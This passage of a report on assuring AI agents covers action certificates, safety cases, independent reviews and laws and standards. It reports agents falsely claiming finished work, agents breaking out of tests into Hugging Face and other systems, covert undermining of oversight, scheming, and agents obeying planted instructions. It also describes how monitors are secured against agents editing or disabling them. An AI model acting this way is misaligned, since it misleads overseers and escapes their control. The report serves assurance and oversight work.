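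The sample TRACE record would be incomplete by this standard. It identifies the agent and the policy, but it has no field for the user's approval of the payment or the $430 total the gate relied on. The tool transcript might contain both if the operator designed it to.

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a certificate for each important action that would fill such gaps. The software adds to it at five points:

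1. It checks whether the action is allowed, and under what conditions.
2. It opens a record for the action.
3. It saves the assumptions behind the decision, such as the total of $430.
4. It waits for a person's approval if the policy requires one.
5. It adds the result and the supporting evidence.

The certificate also states whether the approval could have stopped the action. A log might mark a payment as "reviewed" whether someone had to approve it before it went out or only looked at it afterward. The certificate also describes the destination, including whether it is public and who owns it, which might have helped keep Shane Mac's bank report out of the company's Slack.

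"Proof" here means evidence that someone can replay and check, not a mathematical proof. Wang evaluated the method on 96 traces, expanded from 24 test cases. The system made worse decisions about which actions needed review when it lacked the information about destinations. Removing the integrity checks didn't change those decisions, but it made the evidence unstable. The method comes from a product of Wang's company, and Wang kept part of the benchmark private, so outsiders can't fully check the results.

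### Reports of work that nobody did

An accurate record of an agent's messages can still mislead if it includes a false report that the task is finished. Ng and colleagues collected 31 cases in which an AI system reported success although the result was broken, incomplete, invented or harmful, and one more whose facts are disputed. These cases come from public reports, so they can't show how often this happens. Huang's telephone agent also reported repairs that its diagnostics had not confirmed.

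Ng and colleagues propose that the software around an agent should accept a task as complete only when it has hard evidence, which a fixed program can check without relying on the agent's claims. An agent's report that it has paid the plumber is soft evidence, but the bank's own record of a $70 transfer to the plumber's account is hard evidence if the software gets it directly from the bank. For a coding agent, the software can get hard evidence by rerunning the tests itself. The researchers found a requirement for hard evidence in the documentation of only two of 12 public agent systems.

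Hard evidence can mislead when the check behind it is incomplete. Ng and colleagues cite a study of a coding benchmark in which 7.8% of apparently correct repairs failed when researchers ran the developers' full set of tests. Similarly, the bank's record shows that the plumber received $70, but not whether the plumber was owed it.

### Outside access to the records

An operator can also mislead others, or itself, by supplying only some of its records. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident independently. METR (2026) found that the transcripts they first received were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a broader set in mid-August. Redwood Research notes that the investigators and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe some information that Redwood considered important, so the published report leaves it out. Checking the claims in OpenAI's own report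 was outside the scope of the investigation.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

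A transparency log could make such investigations less dependent on the company's cooperation. If the software registered a numbered fingerprint at the start and end of every run, investigators could count the runs and ask for any missing transcript. They would still need to know that no agent could run without registering. Attestation can help show this, but only for the machines included in it.

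## How is the evidence combined into a safety case?

An operator may have a proof about the payment gate, a count of leaks in sampled runs, and signed records of which software was running. A bank deciding whether to let the assistant move a customer's money needs to know what this evidence shows as a whole. A safety case is a written argument that connects the evidence to that decision.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing, such as "the assistant never pays one recipient more than $500 a day". Evidence establishes facts, and can be a proof or test results, for example. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports the claim. Safety case writers can easily leave the argument out.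 For example, 3,000 clean runs support a claim about ordinary use only if the runs resemble ordinary use, and the argument has to include the reasons why they do.

### Drawing the argument

Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Early cases were usually trees, in which each claim splits into smaller ones. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes GSN as a widely used graph notation. Unlike a tree, a graph can show one assumption supporting several claims, so a reader can see which claims lose support if the assumption is false.

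| GSN element | Shape | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | Deployment 7 is acceptably safe for household use. |
| Strategy (how a claim splits) | Parallelogram | Argue for each rule, then argue that the rules are enough. |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Proof about the gate's code, version 3 |
| Context (scope and definitions) | Rounded rectangle | "Deployment 7" means this model, prompt, policy, tools, permissions and environment. |
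| Assumption | Oval marked A | Every transfer passes through the gate. |
| Justification (a reason for a choice) | Oval marked J | Users said they could bear a loss of $500. |

A diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which works through a GSN case for an advanced AI model, stresses that a solution, drawn as a circle, refers to data or results and is not itself a claim. The circle can therefore hold a test report but not the statement "testing showed that the assistant is safe", which the author has to argue for.

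### A case for the payments assistant

The top claim is that deployment 7 is acceptably safe to send email and make payments for a household user. It covers no other deployment and no business use. Four smaller claims support it, with invented evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cap: in every run, the day's transfers to any one recipient total at most $500. | A machine-checked proof about the gate's code | 1. Every transfer passes through the gate.<br>2. The payment system checks and updates the total in one step.<br>3. The clock is correct. |
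| Revocation: the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access. | A proof about the gate, and tests of both tools | 4. Both tools read the current revocation record. |
| Data: with 95% confidence, at most 1 run in 1,000 emails personal data to an unapproved recipient. | A review of one run from each of 3,000 trial users, which found no leak | 5. Trial users resemble household users.<br>6. Reviewers recognise every leak.<br>7. The records are complete. |
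| Sufficiency: households can bear the harm that the three rules still allow. | A study of past incidents, and interviews with users | 8. The past incidents include every serious kind of harm. |

The cap and revocation claims are exact, so if the first seven assumptions hold, we can be 95% confident that at most 1 run in 1,000 breaks any of the three rules. The sufficiency claim has no number because it depends on people's judgement of what matters to users.

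The 95% accounts only for sampling error, not for doubt about the assumptions, which may be much larger. If the operator is 99% sure of each of the eight assumptions, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 8%. In that case, checking the assumptions is a better use of time than reviewing more runs.

The data claim would weaken gradually if its assumptions were wrong, while the cap claim could fail all at once. If reviewers recognise only 80% of leaks, the clean sample supports a bound of 1 in 800, and the operator needs about 3,750 runs to get back to 1 in 1,000. If the assistant gets a tool that runs code and finds the bank password, the first assumption behind the cap claim is false and the proof no longer limits what the plumber can receive.

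The sufficiency claim is the weakest because a fraudster with ten bank accounts could collect $500 in each, for a total of $5,000 in a day, without the assistant breaking a rule. The proof and the sample would still be sound. The operator could add a cap on total daily payments, but that would create deployment 8, which needs its own safety case.

### Huang's assurance ledger

GSN lets an author place last month's test results under a claim about today's deployment. Huang proposes an assurance ledger that checks for this mismatch. Each entry, called an obligation, specifies a deployment, a requirement, the runs it applies to, and a contract that defines what evidence is enough. The contract can require an exact claim, a risk bound or a count on a named test set. For a count, the requirement must apply in at least a chosen number of runs, and the agent must never violate it.

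The ledger then gives each obligation one of three statuses:

- **Established:** the evidence meets the contract, comes from the same deployment and the same test set or mix of runs, and has supported assumptions.
- **Addressed but not established:** the operator has a method that could produce the right kind of evidence, but the evidence is missing or falls short.
- **Unaddressed:** none of the operator's methods could produce it.

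An addressed obligation may need only more runs or a repair, whereas an unaddressed one needs a new method. Here is the verdict on the telephone company's agent:

| Obligation | Deployment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the twenty rules, on the 456 test runs | Original | Established for those runs only |
| The other thirteen rules, on the same runs | Original | Addressed but not established, because the agent broke each at least once |
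| No restoration after reading that the contract has ended | With gate | Established exactly, if the gate's assumptions hold |
| The other nineteen rules | With gate | Addressed but not established, because nobody ran the agent past a refusal |
| A limit on the probability of breaking any rule | Both | Unaddressed |
| No restoration when the contract has actually ended, whatever the records show | Both | Unaddressed |

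The ledger doesn't show how the original agent would treat customers outside the test set. Its seven established entries met a lenient contract, which required only one applicable run without a violation. The rule about reading a line's record before restoring it applied in 83 runs, and even if those runs were independent, the true violation rate could be as high as 3.5%.

The ledger permits only listed steps from one claim to another, such as adding two risk bounds, and none of these steps changes which deployment a claim is about. An operator therefore can't combine the gate's exact claim with counts from the ungated agent and conclude that the gated agent follows the whole policy. Evidence from one deployment applies to another only if someone separately argues that the change makes no difference to the claim. Huang has applied the ledger to one published collection of runs, so how well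 it works for a large product is unknown.

### Arguing about a learned component

The data claim may depend on a language model that judges whether an email contains personal data. Engineers at the University of York published a method for arguing about such components in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, each with its own evidence and a GSN pattern for the argument. For the assistant's judge, they would be:

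1. Define the judge's role and the harm that its mistakes could cause.
2. Turn this into requirements, such as missing at most 5% of emails with personal data.
3. Show that the training and test data are relevant, accurate and complete enough.
4. Justify how the developers trained the model.
5. Test the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements inside the gate and in use.

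An operator who trains a small classifier can do all six, but one who rents a general-purpose model can do little about the third and fourth, because another company chose the data and the training. Lee, Zhu and colleagues add that the provider may update a rented model outside the operator's control. The operator then has to base the argument on tests of the deployed judge and on some way to notice when it changes.

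### Recording reasons for doubt

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim may be false or its support inadequate. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that turbulence may be worse higher up.

Defeaters are central to Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's framework, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It restricts authors to five kinds of argument step, which for the assistant could look like this:

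- Make a vague claim precise, by replacing "acceptably safe" with the four claims in the table.
- Split a claim into parts, such as one for each rule.
- Replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as arguing from the gate's model to its code.
- Calculate a result, such as 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 clean runs.
- Connect a piece of evidence to the claim it supports.

Most steps should be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are. This leaves fewer steps open to doubt. The framework also requires a search for two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recorded leak. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false, such as the possibility that reviewers overlook a bank balance written in words.

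Whoever writes a safety case can answer a defeater, change the system to remove it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a template with the claim that "Incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". The template records a defeater against the evidence for that claim but leaves it unresolved. If such a doubt is significant and nobody can remove it, the top claim fails.

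Some researchers measure confidence in an argument by counting how many of the doubts about it, called defeaters, have been resolved. An argument with eight of its ten defeaters resolved scores 8|10. But *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. An author could also reach 10|10 by listing and resolving ten easy doubts. Because the content of the list matters more than the score, Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater. A record should include who found the doubt and how, which version it concerns, the limits of any fix, the remaining risk and what should reopen the question. They have tried their record cards on only two case studies.

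### Keeping the case true

A conventional safety case describes a system that rarely changes. In a dynamic safety case, operating data can change the status of a claim after release. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, builds this in through safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a measurement to a claim in the case, with a threshold beyond which the claim no longer holds. For the assistant, the operator could watch for these events:

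| Event | What happens to the case |
|---|---|
| The bank's statement shows $570 paid to one recipient in a day. | The cap claim is false, and payments stop until the operator finds the cause. |
| A second check of the 3,000 reviewed runs finds one leak. | The data bound rises to about 1 in 630, which misses the target. |
| Small firms start using the assistant for payroll. | The case does not cover them. |
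| The provider replaces the language model. | The data claim is void until new runs support it. The cap claim survives if the gate has not changed. |
| The operator adds a tool for posting to Slack. | The whole case is suspended until the operator has checked each assumption and whether the rules are still enough. |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, states the general rule that evidence for one configuration can't be presumed valid after a material change. It is hard to decide which changes are material. Even a new sentence in the prompt may be, since the experiments with coding harnesses suggest that instructions can affect how often an agent does harm. After any change, it is safer to void every claim that depends on the model's behaviour and require the operator to justify keeping it.

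The operator also has to find out about the change. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes linking evidence to its assumptions, so that a change in an assumption invalidates the evidence, and measuring the delay between the two, called "invalidation latency". If the provider changes the model on Monday and the operator notices on Friday, an assistant with 1,000 runs a day has completed about 4,000 runs without a valid data claim.

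### Safety cases for vehicles and AI models

The UL 4600 standard requires a safety case that covers a long list of topics, and an independent assessment of that case. It doesn't set a number of miles that a self-driving car must complete. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, drew on the standard for its own safety case. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the trucks drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. In 2025, Aurora completed the case for driverless trips between Dallas and Houston before starting them. Outsiders can read the claims but not most of the evidence.

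A common approach for AI models has been to argue that the model can't do the harm in question. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere wrote the template with the claim about cyber attacks in 2024. Its steps are to identify ways a model could assist an attack, choose test tasks that represent them, and argue that the risk is low if the model does poorly on those tasks. This argument no longer works for the strongest models' hacking ability, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

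Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in its August edition, contains one of the most detailed public arguments about current models. It isn't a case for a particular product. One part concerns misalignment, where a model with access to an organisation's systems uses it in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, for example by altering safety research. Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight numbered claims:

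1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to undermine oversight on purpose without being noticed.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour widely, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
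6. It would be somewhat likely to prevent such harm from the kind in claim 3.
7. The report considers enough ways in which harm could happen.
8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low.

A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, calls the first claim the most important because several others depend on it. For example, Anthropic has seen no severe, widespread misalignment in earlier models, but this supports the third claim only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment. If the first claim is false, much of the other evidence also loses its force, so the eight claims give less protection than eight independent ones would.

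Part of the fifth claim is a chain of four steps. A misaligned model would make several harmful attempts, many would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then prevent the harm. Even if each step is likely, the whole chain may be only somewhat likely to hold. In a hypothetical case where each step has a 90% chance of holding given the previous ones, the whole chain has about a 66% chance.

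Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low" in August, up from "very low" in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because of uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The same report corrected an earlier conclusion about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, had left out the platforms on which contractors rate its models. The filters against bioweapons did not run there for eleven months, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Checking the evidence stated in the February case for errors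 could not have revealed this gap, because the case contained no claim about those platforms.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the design flaws that let fuel reach a hot pipe. Many of the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of flying.

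Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that because people who write safety cases are asked to show that a system is safe, they tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe.

Anthropic's argument from earlier models resembles the one from the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, since both infer safety from the absence of a disaster. Anthropic at least states explicitly that it would have noticed severe misalignment, which gives reviewers a claim to challenge. They can point out that the company overlooked its models' intrusions into other organisations for up to three months.

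One reply to Leveson is to build the search for faults into the safety case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how Assurance 2.0 uses counterclaims, and whole counter-cases, to reduce confirmation bias. An operator could ask one team to argue that the payments assistant will leak data, and require the case's writers to answer every point. This helps only if the critics are free to raise doubts that the writers can't resolve. If the writers choose the counterclaims, their choice can be biased too.

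Independent review deals with that problem more directly. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They found that the case didn't make clear which decision it supported, lacked adequate models of the system and its surroundings, and offered only weak evidence for some claims. The reviewers could not assess the remaining risk because the case left defeaters unanswered.

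Reviewers at METR have also disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems speeding up AI research. Among other problems, a staff survey Anthropic cited had too small a sample and gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

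The value of such a review depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much more access when it assessed AI research at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers can see METR's overall conclusion about risk but must take much of the reasoning on trust.

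## What do laws and official standards require?

The law can require a company to produce much of the evidence that goes into a safety case, but it rarely specifies how strong the evidence must be. Unlike the certification rules for airliners, none of the laws, standards and official guidance discussed below limits how often an AI agent may break its rules. Most call for an organisation to choose its own limits and document how it chose and checked them.

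### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including recruitment, border control and assessing whether people are creditworthy. The duties below would therefore apply to an agent that decided who gets a loan, but not to an assistant that sends a household's email and pays its plumber, regardless of how much money it moved.

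The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Five articles concern how the system behaves in use.

| Article | What the provider must show | Limit on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | It has identified foreseeable risks, tested the system against thresholds set in advance and judged the remaining risk acceptable. | The provider chooses the thresholds. |
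| 12, logging | The system automatically records events that help people to spot risks and monitor its operation. | None |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system, override its output and stop it while it is in use. | None, but a person must be able to impose one |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system is accurate enough for its purpose and withstands errors and attacks. | The provider declares the level of accuracy. |
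| 72, monitoring after release | It collects and analyses data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. | None |

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration that it complies, and keeps the technical documentation for ten years in case a national authority asks for it. Only some biometric systems need an assessment by an independent body. Other providers can therefore complete the procedure before anyone outside the company reads the evidence. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system, called the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and keep the logs for at least six months.

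Article 9 comes closest to setting a bound. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A claim such as "with 95% confidence, at most 1 run in 1,000 breaks the rule" would fit this wording, but the article sets neither number. If a provider set and met a threshold of one violation in 20 runs, an authority that objected would have to argue that the threshold didn't suit the system's purpose.

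The Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system only after a "substantial modification", whereas Huang treats every change as creating a new system. A substantial modification is a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A new sentence in the prompt may affect compliance, and the provider often can't tell whether it does without rerunning the tests.

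None of the five articles applies yet to the uses in Annex III. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to 2 December 2027.

### Does any European standard cover single actions?

Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave a provider unsure what will satisfy an authority. Harmonised standards are meant to make this clear. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The first draft to go out for public comment covered quality management. It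 went out in October 2025, after the original deadline for the whole set. A month later, the Commission cited the missing standards as a reason to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

For an agent, much depends on whether these standards ask for evidence about the model or about each action. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a discussion site run by the Commission, argues for evidence about each action. It gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless in a test before release, but together they can remove a company's data and destroy the original. The post concludes that effective oversight of an agent needs four things:

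- a recorded decision to allow, review or refuse each important action;
- a risk estimate that includes its own uncertainty;
- a log that reveals tampering;
- a way to update the estimates as the agent's behaviour changes.

The post is one person's reading of the law, and it promotes an open-source tool, Vaara, that produces such records. It also assigns some duties to the wrong party. Article 14 sets design requirements for providers, but the post addresses its demands to deployers. It also assumes that deployers will answer to an independent assessor, though most Annex III systems will never undergo independent assessment.

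The argument is still strong for actions that nobody can undo. Article 14 requires that the people in charge be able to override or reverse the system's output, as appropriate to the circumstances. If the agent is emailing a stranger, they must be able to override it before it sends the email. For a web search, being able to stop the agent afterwards is probably enough.

In a reply to the post, Remy Wehrung objected that the more basic question is why anyone gave one agent permission to read, export and delete. He also warned that supervising every action could remove the benefit of using agents. Henri Sirkkavaara answered that banks already score every transaction and send only a small fraction to a person. Both points apply to the safety case for the payments assistant, which needs a reason for each permission and a record of how the assistant used it.

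In the post's interpretation, the planned standards focus on models. The post includes a request for corrections, but nobody in the discussion named a standard about single actions. This is weak evidence because few people took part, but a provider who waits for a European standard on gates may wait a long time.

### The Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which already apply. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Under these rules, the evidence does go to a regulator. A code of practice published in July 2025, which Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, spells out the duties and lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Companies are asked to define in advance what level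 of risk they will accept, so they choose the limit here too.

The replies from Anthropic and OpenAI that the Commission is assessing concern how the two companies contain and test their models.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market. This makes it harder to apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were being tested. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did enter real companies' systems. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not obviously describe an unplanned escape. A company would also find it harder to rely on the exclusion if the model was already on sale. How the Commission resolves this will determine whether European law covers the stage at which the worst known containment failures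 happened.

### Voluntary practices in the United States

In the United States, the main official documents about agents are voluntary. NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026, but its more concrete project is a set of control overlays. NIST keeps a catalogue of security controls, such as giving each program only the access it needs, and federal agencies must choose their controls from it. An overlay selects and adapts the controls that matter for one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together.

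Under an overlay, the operator shows that controls are in place, typically to its own security assessors. For the payments assistant, they might check that only the gate holds the bank password. This would support the assumption that every transfer passes through the gate, but the overlay would not set the cap.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the most detailed American document on agents that act outside their instructions. "Super intelligence" is the term the US government now prefers for AI. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) published the document's ten practices in October, after agents from several companies had broken out of test environments. The agencies wrote the practices primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little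 supervision, but say they may also apply to deployers.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls.<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity.<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence.<br>6. Limit and shut down undesired activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. |
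| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties.<br>9. Notify the government.<br>10. Share information publicly. |

The first practice includes several measures that would limit an agent's behaviour directly. An organisation should give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network access to a strict list of permitted addresses where possible, and send that traffic through a monitored gateway. It should also have a fast way to stop the agent. These measures are bounds in the same sense as the assistant's three rules, but each organisation decides which addresses to permit.

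The fourth practice addresses the risk that the monitor itself fails. An operator could validate the monitor by planting violations for it to detect. Securing it means denying the agent access to it, so that the agent can't edit it or switch it off. This is necessary because, under the first practice, organisations should expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses and wrong settings.

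Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI. The lines Johnson quotes are about a related matter, testing the controls. In them, the agencies recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before use, and that AI systems do so only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor agents in tests because there is too much data for people to read. People can't replace the AI monitor at that volume, but they can check it with random samples and planted violations.

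The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors. But no organisation has to show anyone that it follows the practices, and reporting incidents to the government is one of the voluntary steps.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or security measures. Unauthorised payments are one of their examples. If an attacker plants an instruction in a document and the agent obeys it, they treat the action as instructed, so the attack is not the primary cause of a control incident. An operator who counted only control incidents could therefore report none in a month when the assistant emailed bank balances to fraudsters who asked for them.

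NSA (2026) describes the scope differently in its own announcement. It urges all organisations that use these systems to adopt the practices, and it defines incidents as actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The joint document's definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the organisation. This makes it more useful for assurance, because an agent that bypasses a control without doing harm has still shown that the control doesn't work.

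### Why a certified company can run an unsafe agent

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to govern its AI. The requirements include assessing the risks and effects of the organisation's AI systems, conducting internal audits and correcting any faults found. An organisation can ask an independent certification body to check that it meets them. Certification is voluntary, although a customer may insist on it.

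The certificate applies to the organisation. Suppose two companies offer payment assistants, one with a daily cap of $500 and the other with a cap of $50,000. Both could hold the certificate if each had assessed the risk, recorded who accepted it and reviewed the decision on schedule. Either could change its language model and keep the certificate if it followed its own procedure for changes. An auditor reads a sample of the company's records and interviews staff, but does not need to run the assistant.

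ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids companies from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in a way that suggests the product itself conforms. This rule is meant to prevent mistakes such as a buyer reading "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" as a statement about an agent's behaviour.

The certificate still weakly supports several assumptions in the assistant's safety case. These assumptions depend on routine work, such as keeping complete records and noticing when the provider changes the model, and a company with audited routines is more likely to do that work. The certificate provides no evidence about the leak rate.

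Standards on testing deal more directly with behaviour. ISO and IEC are developing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119, which applies established software testing methods to AI systems. It includes work on red teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Such standards can make results from two laboratories comparable. An operator who follows one can show a customer or regulator how it tested a deployment, but someone else still has to decide which result is good enough.

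### Singapore and Canada

Singapore's government published a voluntary governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It gives organisations four tasks: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users to act responsibly. The first task suits this kind of assurance well, because an organisation limits an agent mainly by restricting its tools, data and permissions, and a gate can enforce those restrictions. The organisation sets the limits itself and doesn't have to prove to anyone that they hold.

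*Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) recommends tighter limits on what agents should do than any of the documents above. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued it in July with its counterparts in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be dropped or simplified before handing it to an agent.

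Taken literally, this advice would rule out a company's version of the payments assistant, because bank balances are sensitive and a wrong transfer may be impossible to recover. A proof that the assistant never pays more than $500 a day to one recipient would not make it acceptable, since the advice depends on the kind of task, not the strength of the evidence. That is reasonable for an organisation that has no means of checking an agent, but it gives little help to one that has a verified gate and wants to know whether the gate is enough. Companies already sell agents that handle purchases and refunds.

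*U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) describes Canada's newer guidance, a set of federal recommendations published in December. The recommendations explain how organisations can restrict agents' access and limit the damage if something goes wrong. Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, wrote them.

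### Can a program check a legal duty?

A gate could apply legal rules the same way it applies the assistant's cap, if someone could write the law as code. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested this with a gate called VeriWeave, which allows each proposed action, sends it to a person for review, or denies it. A rule that denies an action always overrides one that allows it, and an action that no rule covers goes to review.

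The gate also requires particular kinds of evidence. To deploy new software, an agent might need an approved change request, test results and a plan for undoing the change. Other documents can't substitute for a missing change request. Even when the agent has all three documents, the gate sends the action to a person, because the documents show that the preparations are complete, not that anyone has accepted responsibility.

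The researchers wrote 150 scenarios based on 21 EU and Austrian legal sources, divided equally among public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. Two people with relevant experience independently decided what should happen in each. They chose to allow 80 actions, review 20 and deny 50. The researchers compared these answers with those of VeriWeave, two general-purpose policy engines (Cedar and OPA) and Gemma 4 31B, a language model that read the facts and summaries of the law.

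| System | Same answer as the two people | Permitted actions sent to review | Other actions wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave | 120 of 150 | 30 of 80 | 0 of 70 |
| Cedar | 120 of 150 | 30 of 80 | 0 of 70 |
| OPA | 120 of 150 | 30 of 80 | 0 of 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 146 of 150 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 70 |

The three engines scored identically because they applied equivalent rules. The researchers had labelled the scenarios before the two people gave their answers, and those labels also differed from the people's answers in 30 cases. In all 30, the researchers had chosen review for an action that the people would allow. The engines apparently reproduced the researchers' cautious reading of the law perfectly. The test measured that reading, so a better engine would not have improved the score.

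The caution uses up reviewers' limited capacity. The engines sent 50 actions to review when the two people thought that 20 needed it.

Gemma wrongly approved none of the 70 actions that should not have gone ahead, but this is limited evidence for letting a language model apply the law. Even if the 70 were a random sample of real actions, the result would support only an upper bound of 4.2% on the rate of wrong approvals. The researchers constructed the cases, so the result doesn't support even that bound. They also tested VeriWeave on 60,000 synthetic cases that included forged and outdated evidence, and it wrongly allowed nothing, but they did not give Gemma that test. VeriWeave's result is weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests, because the correct answers followed the same principles as the gate.

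The two people agreed on all 150 scenarios, which suggests that the scenarios were unusually clear. Im and a second person agreed much less often about customer-service runs. The 150 scenarios also stated facts that an agent's operator would have to find out, such as how sensitive the data was and whether it would leave the organisation. Finding out such facts is also the hard part of applying the assistant's data rule.

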